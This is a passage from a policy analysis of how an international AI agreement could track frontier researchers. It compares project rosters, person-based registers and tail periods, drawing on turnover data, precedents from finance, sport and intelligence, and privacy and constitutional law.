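Interviews might also reach people whom the government had not chosen for their loyalty. A secret project that needs 50 experts would probably have to approach more than 50, because some would refuse. Those who refused would still be on the register and would know that someone had been recruiting. Under a project rule, inspectors could question them only if they were working on a declared project, and only about that project. The government could approach only people certain to accept, or threaten those who refused, but either would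 make recruitment slower and riskier. To find those who refused, inspectors would have to interview some people who had not been flagged, since turning down a job might leave nothing unusual in a person's records.

### Training new people instead

A government could avoid the register by training people who had never done restricted research. If all 50 members of the secret project were new, none would be among the 5,000 people registered. The check would still flag about 250 people, all of them falsely.

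A person rule could include newcomers through its trigger for adjacent work, which would put some doctoral students on the register. Inspectors might then notice if several of the best students at one university took obscure government jobs. But including students could expand the register from 5,000 people towards 70,000, and in the worked example that expansion cut the share of flags that were real from 15% to 1.3%. Widening the register to catch newcomers therefore makes it harder to find established experts who have joined a secret project.

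It is unclear how good a team of newcomers would be. Scher thinks the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare. But the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 published papers detailed enough for Barnett to list 36 of their methods, and a student can read the same papers. What the papers leave out, such as how to rescue a failing run, would be easier to learn from someone who had done it.

Inspectors could detect a secret project through its need for teachers. The MIRI draft would forbid states to assist prohibited research, including by teaching it, and the people best able to teach it would mostly be on the register because of their past work. A government would then have to hide a few experienced instructors instead of 50 researchers. This would be much easier, but inspectors might notice the instructors' absence if they were among the few hundred people watched most closely.

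## What happens to people between projects?

A researcher who leaves a declared project drops off its roster but keeps what they learned there. If they join another declared project a week later, inspectors lose track of them only briefly. But they might instead spend three years doing work that nobody has to declare. Some may be joining a secret project, but most people who leave have ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or exhaustion. An agreement has to specify the obligations of these people too.

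### How often do frontier AI staff move?

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. They include employees of every kind, and Meta's figure covers the whole company.

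If these recruits left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of them a year and OpenAI about 18%. SignalFire (2026) has no newer retention figures for these companies, but reports attrition of about 9%, presumably per year, among engineers at 12 large technology firms. The real difference between the AI companies and these firms may be smaller, because new recruits often leave sooner than established staff. Annual rates of 11% to 18% would mean roughly 550 to 900 departures a year among the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate.

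Some other figures make turnover look higher than it is. A post on the hiring site TalentProfile puts the average tenure of OpenAI's US employees at about 16 months and cites this as a sign of a transient workforce. But OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been nearly doubling every year. A company growing that fast would have an average tenure of about 18 months even if nobody left, because most of its employees would be new.

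Senior people may move more than the rest. In 2024, Sherwood News had a data company trace the 702 OpenAI employees who had signed an open letter supporting chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The vast majority were still at OpenAI, but only three of its 11 co-founders were. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that the most technically significant people do not stay anywhere for long, and notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years. Such examples may exaggerate the pattern, because famous people who change jobs get more attention than those who stay.

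*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent data on where people go. The data company Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to analyze 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies, excluding managers and executives. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These companies would presumably have declared projects of their own, so many of these people would leave one roster and soon appear on another. The other 40% are more likely to drop out of coverage under a project rule, though some of them will have joined other large developers.

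A verification authority might be able to follow most people by watching a few companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It maps moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records. By 2022, the top tenth of recruiting firms received 73% of the moves by people leaving AI jobs, up from 56% in 2010.

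But the leading firms changed, so the authority would have to revise its list of companies often. In the United States, only 73% of the most central firms in the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other work. The study identifies AI jobs by keywords, so most of the people in it have probably never worked on a frontier model. It leaves out moves between the three regions, which matter most for an international agreement, and it dates each move by the year the new job started, so it does not show how long people spent between jobs.

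### Start-ups, paid leave and changes of role

Researchers who start companies can be absent from any roster for years. In August 2026, four senior Google researchers, including DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean, left to found a start-up called Discovery Loop, as Nolan reports. Others return to a roster quickly. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, was reported to be rejoining OpenAI days after announcing her departure, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Whole teams can also return at once. In May, DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from the start-up Contextual AI in a single deal (Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026)).

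Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer while at Google, then co-founded Character.AI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, and that he left again for OpenAI in June 2026. A project-based rule would have covered his years at Character.AI only if the company's training runs had been large enough to declare.

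Some people spend the interval on paid leave under a non-compete clause, which stops an employee from joining a rival for a fixed time after leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies have used strict non-competes to keep their researchers. At DeepMind, they reportedly last six to twelve months for some UK staff. California does not enforce such clauses against employees, so this kind of gap is less common at companies based there. The gap may also get shorter in the UK. According to Mondaq, one option in a government working paper would limit non-competes to three months for people above a salary threshold and ban them for people below it. The UK's competition authority, the CMA (2026), has endorsed that general approach.

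People also leave projects without leaving their employer. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, to work including its Gemini models, genomics and nuclear fusion. AlphaFold2 is not a general-purpose model, but a frontier team could break up in the same way. Data on changes of employer would miss these reassignments, while a roster for one project would record them as departures.

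### One career under three rules

Dana is a hypothetical researcher at an AI company in London. The table shows when she would be covered under a project rule, a person rule, and a project rule with a 24-month tail period that begins when she leaves the declared project. In this example, the UK has joined the agreement, the training run involves restricted research, and all the dates are hypothetical.

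| Months | What Dana does | Project-based | Person-based | Project-based with 24-month tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Works on a declared training run | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 13–18 | Moves to product work at the same company | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 19–24 | Resigns and takes six months' leave | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 25–36 | Teaches at a university | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
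| 37–48 | Works at a small start-up | Not covered, unless it declares a project | Covered | Not covered, unless it declares a project |
| 49 onwards | Lives in a state outside the agreement | Not covered | Covered on paper | Not covered |

The project rule covers Dana for 12 of her 48 months in the UK, and the tail raises this to 36. But the tail expires just as she joins the start-up, which is probably when inspectors would most like to know what she is doing. If the tail began when she left the company instead, it would last until month 42 and cover the first half of her time at the start-up. A drafter therefore needs to specify when the 24 months begin, as well as the length of the tail.

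Whether product work is covered may also depend on how the agreement defines a project. An agreement that treats later development as part of the same project would keep Dana on the roster if she fine-tunes the model she helped to train, but not if she designs the app that customers use, even though she might still see the training team every day.

Leave causes a different problem for the person rule. The specimen clause in this report requires notice when a person changes employer, but it is unclear whether resigning without a new job counts. Some employers put people on "garden leave", where they stay on the payroll during their notice period but do no work. Dana would then have the same employer for another six months and nothing to report. The clause should probably also require notice when a person stops doing technical work.

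At the university, the person rule would cover Dana but not necessarily the students who learn from her. Once she moved abroad, her duties would be hard to enforce under either the person rule or a tail. If she had moved in month 19, the remaining 18 months of her tail would have been of little use to inspectors.

The tail column also leaves open what "covered" means. If the tail extended only the duty to answer questions about the project, inspectors could ask Dana about the old training run but would have no right to know where she works now. A tail meant to reveal new jobs would also have to include a duty to report them.

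### How other regimes deal with departures

Three existing regimes place duties on people who have left a job or a sport. The regimes differ considerably in which duties continue and for how long.

FINRA is the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms under government supervision. *Retention of Jurisdiction*, a section of its by-laws, keeps people under FINRA's jurisdiction for two years after they leave the industry. During that time, FINRA can file a complaint about something they did before leaving, or if they refuse to provide information. A 1992 FINRA notice confirms that their duty to provide information lasts as long as this jurisdiction does.

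When a registered person leaves, the firm files a notice of termination. If the firm amends the notice within two years to disclose possible misconduct, FINRA's two-year period for filing a complaint restarts. For example, if a broker left in January 2025 and the firm amended its notice in December 2026, FINRA could file a complaint until December 2028. An AI agreement could include a similar rule, so that Dana's tail would restart if her old company disclosed in month 35 that the training run had broken the rules.

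FINRA's jurisdiction over former brokerage staff concerns their conduct before they left, and its by-law on departures does not require a former broker to report a new job as a teacher. Under a separate rule, a person's registration normally lapses after two years away and they have to pass the qualifying exam again to return, although people who complete annual training can extend this period to five years. The rule assumes that professional knowledge goes out of date, which is a reason to scrutinize a broker more but would be a reason to scrutinize an AI researcher less.

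Anti-doping rules address people who return in more detail. Under the World Anti-Doping Code in force since 2021, leading athletes in a registered testing pool must report where they will be, including a 60-minute slot each day when testers can find them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation. An athlete can end these duties by giving written notice of retirement. To compete again at national or international level, they must give six months' written notice and be available for testing during that time.

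This model is attractive for AI because it places almost no burden on people who have really left. But athletes compete in public, so a sports authority can easily tell when someone has returned without notice. An AI researcher who joins a declared project will appear on its roster anyway, and one who joins a secret project is unlikely to give notice. The requirement might still help with prosecutions, because it may be easier to prove that someone failed to give notice than to prove exactly what a secret project was doing. It is also less clear how inspectors would use the six months. They could interview the researcher about the time away, but they would have nothing comparable to a blood test.

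The closest precedent is probably section 3073a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers former US intelligence staff and contractors whose posts gave them access to exceptionally sensitive information. For 30 months after leaving such a post, they may not do national security, intelligence, military or internal security work for a foreign government or for an organisation that a foreign government controls or largely funds. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria.

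The head of the person's former agency can waive either ban for renewable periods of up to five years if this would not harm national security. Time under a waiver does not count toward the 30 months. If someone obtained a one-year waiver six months after leaving, the general ban would end 42 months after they left instead of 30.

Former staff also have to report any such foreign work when they accept it and at least once a year after that. The law sets a start date for this duty but no end date, so the Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* tells its former intelligence staff to report jobs accepted "during or after" any period in which they would need a waiver. A person who deliberately fails to report can go to prison for up to five years.

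The duty used to be shorter. When Congress introduced it, people had to report for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. This is only one case, but it suggests that governments may extend post-employment duties once they exist.

| | What brings people in | What continues after they leave | What ends it |
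|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Registering with or working for a brokerage firm | Answering for past conduct and providing information | Two years, unless a new disclosure restarts the clock |
| Anti-doping rules | Selection for a testing pool | Six months' notice and testing, but only before a return | Written notice of retirement ends the whereabouts duty |
| US intelligence staff | Holding a designated post | Limits on some foreign work, and reports of it | 30 months for the general ban, with no end date for reports or for the ban on six countries |

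The intelligence rule applies to people who take particular posts, much as a project rule applies to people who join particular projects, but some of its duties last for life. It shows that a government can have lasting coverage without listing everyone who has dangerous knowledge. Agencies must require people in designated posts to sign an agreement to report, and an AI developer could ask for the same before adding anyone to a declared project. Former staff can also request a written opinion on whether the rule covers a proposed job, which might have helped Dana before joining the start-up.

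But the law requires much less of most people than a register of AI researchers would. A former intelligence officer who teaches history in Ohio, for example, has no foreign employment to report. Under the law, the United States also supervises its own former employees, and it does not let China check the results.

### How long should a tail last?

The length of a tail should depend partly on how quickly knowledge of training methods goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, someone who stopped learning two years ago would need about nine times as much computing as a current frontier researcher to get the same result. After six months the factor would be about 1.7, and after five years about 243. The handicap would be smaller in practice because people who leave can still read published papers.

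In 2025, DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on publishing some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to the Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Together with non-competes of six to twelve months, the embargo is a rough indication that much of the commercial value of a secret fades within about a year.

However, a company mainly wants to stay ahead of its competitors, while an agreement has to account for what a person could still build. A method that no longer gives DeepMind an advantage might still be good enough to train a banned model with extra chips. General skill also lasts longer than knowledge of a particular method. Google and OpenAI both wanted Shazeer years after the transformer paper, although he had kept building models, so his case doesn't show what happens to someone who stops.

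Under a halt agreement, researchers' knowledge would go out of date more slowly because frontier development would have largely stopped. Most frontier researchers would leave their projects at about the same time, when the halt began, so a 24-month tail would release nearly all of them from coverage together two years later, when their knowledge might still be close to the best available. A short tail makes more sense where declared frontier training continues and former staff's knowledge falls behind.

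A fixed period has the advantage that everyone knows when it ends and nobody has to judge how dangerous a particular person still is. It also keeps the number of people covered manageable. With 550 to 900 departures a year, a 24-month tail would cover at most about 1,100 to 1,800 former staff at a time, and fewer if many of them joined other declared projects. The weakness is that people can wait it out. A start-up that wanted to avoid attention could hire Dana in month 37 without having to explain it.

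Renewal on review would let the authority keep covering a few people for longer. It could release someone who had taught mathematics for two years and keep covering someone who had advised companies on large training runs. But reviewing 5,000 people every two years would mean 2,500 decisions a year, or about ten every working day. Officials would also have an incentive to renew by default, since they would be blamed far more for releasing a future violator than for continuing to cover a harmless teacher. It would help if coverage ended automatically unless the authority gave specific reasons to extend it. The US intelligence law does the opposite for its six listed countries, where the ban remains unless the former employee applies for and gets a waiver.

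The case for having no end date is strongest where the duty is light and the knowledge stays dangerous. One report a year is a small demand on someone who could help restart frontier training under a halt. The draft from If Anyone Builds It would be much more intrusive, with open-ended monitoring of employment and whereabouts. Permanent coverage would also keep enlarging the register. If people left at the same rate, companies replaced them and nobody returned, a register that began with 5,000 current staff would contain 10,500 to 14,000 people after ten years. Many of them would be of no interest to inspectors and would only add to the false flags.

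These duties can end at different times. Two years seems defensible for questions about an old training run, because memories fade and inspectors can also look at the developer's records. It seems too short for reports of new jobs if the aim is to notice experts gathering somewhere unexpected. If Dana had been required to tell inspectors each year who employed her, for five years (an assumed figure) after the run, they would have learned about the start-up while she was there, and she would still have owed them a report when she left the country.

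## What would each rule cost in paperwork, privacy and freedom?

Telling an inspector once a year who employs you takes a few minutes. The total burden of a personnel rule depends on how many people have to file these reports and what governments do with the resulting list.

### How many people are there to cover?

Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups that an agreement might cover.

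| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, and one executive's guess of fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies, which sum to 896,000 |
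| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Eight million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 4.8 million students of one online course |

Only the figure of 5,000 starts from lists of named contributors. Scher and colleagues counted 1,135 contributors for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies without such lists.

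This headcount is weak. Google's list supplies 42% of the total, and each developer decides whom to credit. Anyone who worked on Llama 3 and then moved to OpenAI in time for GPT-5 may be counted twice. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, so some people on them will have left the field. The true number could easily be 3,000 or 8,000, but it is probably not 50,000.

A register that began with these lists would also be lopsided, because the three American companies name 2,164 people and the three Chinese companies name 544. American negotiators might object to declaring about four times as many people as China, even if the gap mostly reflects different habits of giving credit.

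### How much paperwork would there be?

The table assumes quarterly returns and six developers with one declared project each. It also assumes that an official spends 15 minutes checking each person's details and works 1,750 hours a year. The last row uses Hugging Face's eight million users as a stand-in for everyone with basic knowledge.

| Rule | People covered | Returns a year | Officials needed |
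|---|---|---|---|
| Rosters from six developers | 5,000 | 24 | About 3 |
| Register of technical staff | 5,000 | 20,000 | About 3 |
| Register as large as conference attendance | 70,000 | 280,000 | 40 |
| Register of people with basic knowledge | 8 million | 32 million | About 4,600 |

The project rule saves less paperwork than the gap between 24 returns and 20,000 suggests. If six developers employ 5,000 people on their projects, each roster averages more than 800 names, and the 24 rosters together contain the same 20,000 entries as the register. The project rule saves work mainly because six personnel departments can export the names from a database, while the register requires 5,000 people to remember a deadline.

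Notices of change add little to the number of filings. At the departure rates estimated earlier, 11% to 18% a year, a register of 5,000 people would receive 550 to 900 notices of a new employer annually, and a register of 70,000 would receive 7,700 to 12,600. Under a project rule covering 5,000 people, developers would report each departure and each replacement, which comes to roughly 1,100 to 1,800 notices, plus others for people who move between teams. A drafter could replace the register's quarterly return with a yearly confirmation of details, which would reduce the total for 5,000 people to fewer than 6,000 filings a year.

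Paperwork is therefore a weak reason to reject a register of a few thousand people, and even a register of 70,000 would need only a modest office. Interviews would take far more work. At the 20 a week assumed earlier, inspectors would need almost five years to interview 5,000 people once, and 67 years to interview 70,000.

### Who does the work?

Under a project rule, the developer files the paperwork, and employees do nothing until an inspector wants to speak to them. If the filing omits a name, the developer has broken the rule, and a large AI company has lawyers to handle the violation.

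A person rule moves much of this burden to governments and individuals. The government must find people who no longer work for any AI company, decide whether they meet the definition, and tell them if they do. Individuals must notice when their circumstances change. If 2% of quarterly returns were late (an assumed figure), officials would have to chase 400 late returns a year from a register of 5,000 people, or 5,600 from a register of 70,000. Nearly all would be late because someone forgot, but officials would be unable to tell them apart from the late returns of people with something to hide.

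People who forget to file would also face legal penalties without a company to support them. It would be fairer to require any current employer to file on the person's behalf, and to treat a first late return as an error. Scher and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem for chip companies by monitoring the companies instead of their staff, because a few rogue engineers could hardly build a chip factory alone.

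### A job can be left, but a past cannot

Under a project rule, the duties come with a job. An engineer can read the terms before accepting and can end the duties by resigning, subject to any tail period, though this choice is limited if every employer in the field runs declared projects. Under a person rule based on past work, someone who trained a model in 2024 would have duties they had no warning of and could not end by resigning.

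Privacy law would probably treat the two lists differently for this reason. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for a specified purpose, collect no more than they need, and keep it no longer than necessary. A roster meets these tests fairly easily, since its purpose is narrow and the project eventually ends. The keepers of a permanent register would have to justify still holding the address of someone who left AI ten years ago. Sending either list to a foreign authority raises further questions. A treaty and its implementing laws could settle many of them, and governments can claim exemptions for national security, so privacy law seems more likely to shape a register than to prevent one.

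Neither specimen clause forbids anyone from taking a job. A register could still affect careers, because a small company might prefer not to hire someone whose arrival brings inspectors. The trigger for adjacent work could also discourage students from entering harmless fields close to restricted research.

For freedom of movement, the important difference is whether a rule requires people to give notice before they travel or to ask permission. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, and allows only restrictions that are lawful and necessary for aims such as national security. In its General Comment 27 of 1999, the UN committee that interprets the covenant said that stopping someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets would fail this test. An AI researcher whose only risk factor is knowledge is in a similar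 position. The United States has ratified the covenant, but China has only signed it.

### China already restricts travel by AI staff

China appears to have something like a person-based list for its own purposes. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which lists founders, researchers and executives among those affected. Officials add people according to how important they are to the country, not just by seniority or employer. This is a person rule triggered by importance, which is even vaguer than skill.

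China's travel controls have expanded. Some private-sector engineers previously had to report trips but did not necessarily need approval. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that by late September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials reportedly plan to keep adding people to the list, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many are on it. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the ministry concerned did not comment.

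China has published separate rules on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). They apply to people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may threaten industrial or technological security" (state-run China Daily, quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). An exit ban on a suspect differs from a travel permit requirement for someone who has done nothing wrong, although a researcher on the travel list may have reason to fear both.

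China uses these controls to keep talent and secrets in the country, whereas an international register would be meant to reassure other countries. The same names could serve both purposes, so China could fill in a register quickly. But doing so would give Washington a list of the people China most wants to keep, which American recruiters and intelligence officers would want.

Travel controls would also weaken the whistleblower protections in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues would forbid states from restricting a whistleblower's movement in retaliation, and would offer safe-conduct travel documents and asylum. But a researcher who needs a permit to leave cannot easily reach a country that offers asylum, and neither can their children. A restriction imposed before any disclosure would not count as retaliation. An agreement that relies on interviews abroad or on whistleblowers should therefore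 require states to grant exit permission to people on the register who need to travel for either purpose.

### What would the US Constitution allow?

American law raises different problems. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses the legal risks of licensing the release of AI models and of classifying AI research as secret. It does not discuss registers of people, so what follows about registers is an inference from that analysis. MIRI's summary page, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), describes the analysis as a starting point because the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

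Mark and Scher conclude that government use of classification to stop researchers from publishing would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it happens. US courts presume such bans unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

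In 1979 a district court stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided the question. But even in that case, the government could point to the harm nuclear weapons had already done. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had produced no comparable demonstration of harm, and that there was no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks.

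A roster or register does not itself forbid any speech, so listing names is probably the easiest part to defend. An agreement might also require the same people to submit papers for review before publication or to obey the MIRI draft's ban on teaching prohibited research, and those duties would be harder to defend. In the 1990s, the academic Daniel Bernstein complained that export licensing rules prevented him from teaching an encryption algorithm he had written or presenting it at conferences. A district court agreed that the rules restrained his speech, although its decision does not bind other courts.

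The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that Congress could ban people from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. By similar reasoning, courts might uphold a ban on teaching the members of an identified secret AI project, but they seem much less likely to uphold a ban on teaching a method to anyone at all.

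The closest parallel to a personal register in Mark and Scher's analysis is an appeals court decision upholding a requirement that sellers of trading-advice software register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The requirement applied to people because of what they sold, so the case would be a better precedent for a project rule than for one that covers a person who has stopped working in AI.

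Mark and Scher think that due process, the requirement of fair legal procedure, poses little difficulty for licensing AI companies. Requiring an individual to attend interviews for years without a hearing seems harder to justify. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing system needs if it restricts speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government. A register would benefit from all four. People could then see why they were listed, ask for removal, and appeal if the authority refused.

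They also expect courts to insist that Congress pass new legislation before an agency takes on such powers. Even with that legislation, a researcher could refuse under the Fifth Amendment to give answers that might incriminate them, unless the government granted immunity. Under either rule, if restricted research were a crime, this right would protect the people inspectors most wanted to question.

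### What else could a government do with the list?

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, secrets could leak and bad actors could misuse some of his 28 mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblower channels low-risk and thinks other measures would need extremely careful implementation. He also notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

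A repressive government could misuse a register more easily than a roster, because a register records people's moves from job to job. The government could use a duty to report changes of address to keep track of a researcher who had criticised it, and could tell foreign critics that the agreement required it to do so.

A list of names can also put the people on it in physical danger. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attacks. A government that feared similar killings might refuse to give a rival its researchers' names and addresses.

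Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because as few as one to ten people could be the first to control a superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. They would limit abuse through multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency. If one accepts their view of superintelligence, this is a serious argument for an agreement. It is a much weaker argument for a register, since chip limits and project rosters together might prevent the same concentration of power with less surveillance. Defenders of the register have to show that it catches enough additional violations to justify the extra intrusion.

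Rosters also pose a security problem. A War on the Rocks article on monitoring computing points out that an adversary can learn more from narrow compliance data by combining it with hiring, publications and satellite images. The same seems true of staff lists. If a quarterly roster showed 60 people moving from pre-training to post-training, a rival could guess that a new model was a few months from release. The article proposes "filterability", which means designing the system so that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. For a roster, this might mean leaving out job titles unless inspectors have a reason to ask for them.

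### Could governments keep the names sealed?

A lighter arrangement would leave each list with the government or company that compiled it, and inspectors would see entries only on request. Scher thinks disclosing records this way would be more acceptable than stationing auditors inside an organisation but provide weaker evidence. One reason is that whoever holds a list can change it after learning what the inspectors want to know.

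Cryptography can prevent that trick. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a way for North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations without giving the United States a "target list". North Korea would commit to a complete declaration and reveal it one site at a time. They did not apply the method to people, but it could work in much the same way for a list of researchers.

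1. The government writes an entry for each person and adds a long random number to it.
2. It puts each entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find a second text that gives the same string.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last string is its root.
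4. The government gives the verification authority only the root. Changing any entry would change the root, so the government can no longer alter its list unnoticed.
5. When inspectors want to interview someone, the government reveals that person's entry and the few hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the result matches, the entry was on the original list. The inspectors learn nothing about anyone else.

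For 5,000 people, the tree would need 13 levels, because 2¹³ is 8,192. Opening one entry would take 13 other hashes. A list of 70,000 would take only 17, so a long list would be hardly any harder to handle. The random number in the first step helps hide who is on the list. Without it, an inspector could hash the name and employer of every well-known researcher and look for matches among the hashes that the government reveals.

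Philippe and colleagues also allow layered entries. The first layer might give a researcher's role and the second their name, which the government would reveal only before an interview. To keep the list current, the government could make a new commitment each quarter that includes a hash of the previous one, so that it could not later change earlier commitments.

It is harder to show that a person is missing from the list. For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues divide the map into 151,200 points and give each one a position in the tree, whether or not it contains a site. If the United States suspects a location, North Korea can open that position and show whether it declared anything there. People have no coordinates, so a government could assign positions by passport number instead, but some people have two passports, and inspectors may know only a name with several English spellings.

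If the parties solved this, inspectors could test a register using names they already had. Suppose a government had left out a random 10% of the people it should have listed. Inspectors who asked about 20 qualifying researchers would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing. In practice, a government would leave out people foreigners had never heard of, and the inspectors would find nothing. The government would also learn from each question whom the inspectors were interested in, which could endanger a whistleblower's colleagues.

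An escrow protects the names from foreign governments, but the researchers' own government still has the full list and can use it to repress them. Sealing the list also doesn't ensure that it is accurate. An escrow would be most useful between two governments that are each willing to compile an honest list but unwilling to hand it over, which may describe the United States and China. It works equally well for rosters and registers, so a drafter worried about poaching or espionage could use it for either.

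## Can the two rules be combined, and does the right mix depend on the agreement?

A drafter can apply different rules to different people. Rosters are cheap, but inspectors lose track of people who leave. A register follows those people, but it is more intrusive and produces many false flags. An agreement could therefore use rosters for most people and add person-based duties where they are most likely to reveal something. No proposal appears to set out such a mix in full. The three procedures below are the author's own, although they borrow parts from existing drafts.

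### A roster with a tail period

Before joining a declared project, a researcher signs a document setting out their obligations after leaving. The developer adds them to the roster and later reports the date they leave. During the tail period that follows, the researcher answers questions about the project and tells the verification authority about each new job. Coverage ends automatically at the end of that period.

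Inspectors would therefore no longer lose track of people as soon as they resigned. But someone who left OpenAI a month before the agreement took effect would never have been on a roster, so their tail would never start. The agreement would cover no former staff on its first day, and coverage would take the full length of the tail to reach its normal level. The mixture also keeps some weaknesses of the plain project rule. It still misses the staff of undeclared projects and people whose early experiments never counted as part of a project, and people who leave a project can escape coverage by waiting for the tail to expire.

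### A short register beside the rosters

Another option is to keep rosters for everyone and follow only the most important experts from job to job.

1. Developers file their rosters and mark the people who made the main technical decisions on each project.
2. The verification authority and the governments use these marks to agree on a register of perhaps 300 people. The number is an assumption, based on the common belief that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.
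3. Each government tells the people on the register why they are there and how to appeal.
4. These people report any change of employer or country and attend one interview a year, wherever they work.
5. The authority reviews the register annually and removes anyone who no longer meets the criteria.

At 20 interviews a week, inspectors could see all 300 people in 15 weeks. A short register could also reduce the share of flags that are false. If 15 of the 50 members of the secret project in the earlier example were on the register, the same check would flag about 14 of them and about 14 innocent people. Half of the flags would be correct, compared with 15% for a register of 5,000.

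This advantage disappears if the project can manage with fewer famous researchers. If only three of its members were on the register, the share of correct flags would fall back to about 15%. A government that knew the criteria could recruit people who had just missed them. The 301st most important researcher could leave for an undeclared start-up and no longer be tracked, as under the plain project rule. A short register is also no safer than a long one from a government that falsifies its entries.

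### Duties that begin with a suspicion

Under the lightest of the three mixtures, nobody has duties outside a declared project until inspectors have specific evidence.

1. The verification authority receives information that suggests a violation, such as a whistleblower's report or an unfamiliar training method in code from a monitored data centre.
2. It asks the government concerned to explain. The dispute process in the draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it.
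3. If the explanation is unconvincing, a judge decides whether the evidence justifies placing duties on particular people. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants, and the same judge could approve these orders.
4. The people named in the order attend interviews and report where they work for six months (an assumed period).
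5. The order lapses unless inspectors present new evidence.

Most researchers would never notice this rule after leaving a project. It could also reach people whom neither specimen clause covers, such as an electrician who wired a secret data centre. Such a rule would have given the IAEA the right to question the people who had worked at Lavisan-Shian.

But the rule is useless without a lead, and a well-run secret project may not produce one. Even with a lead, inspectors would have no earlier record of where the suspects had worked, and they might struggle to get permission to act. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows inspectors to enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But each challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory. If orders against individuals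 needed the same consent, they would be hardest to obtain in the two countries where they matter most.

Removing the veto might not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. Governments may be reluctant to accuse each other formally.

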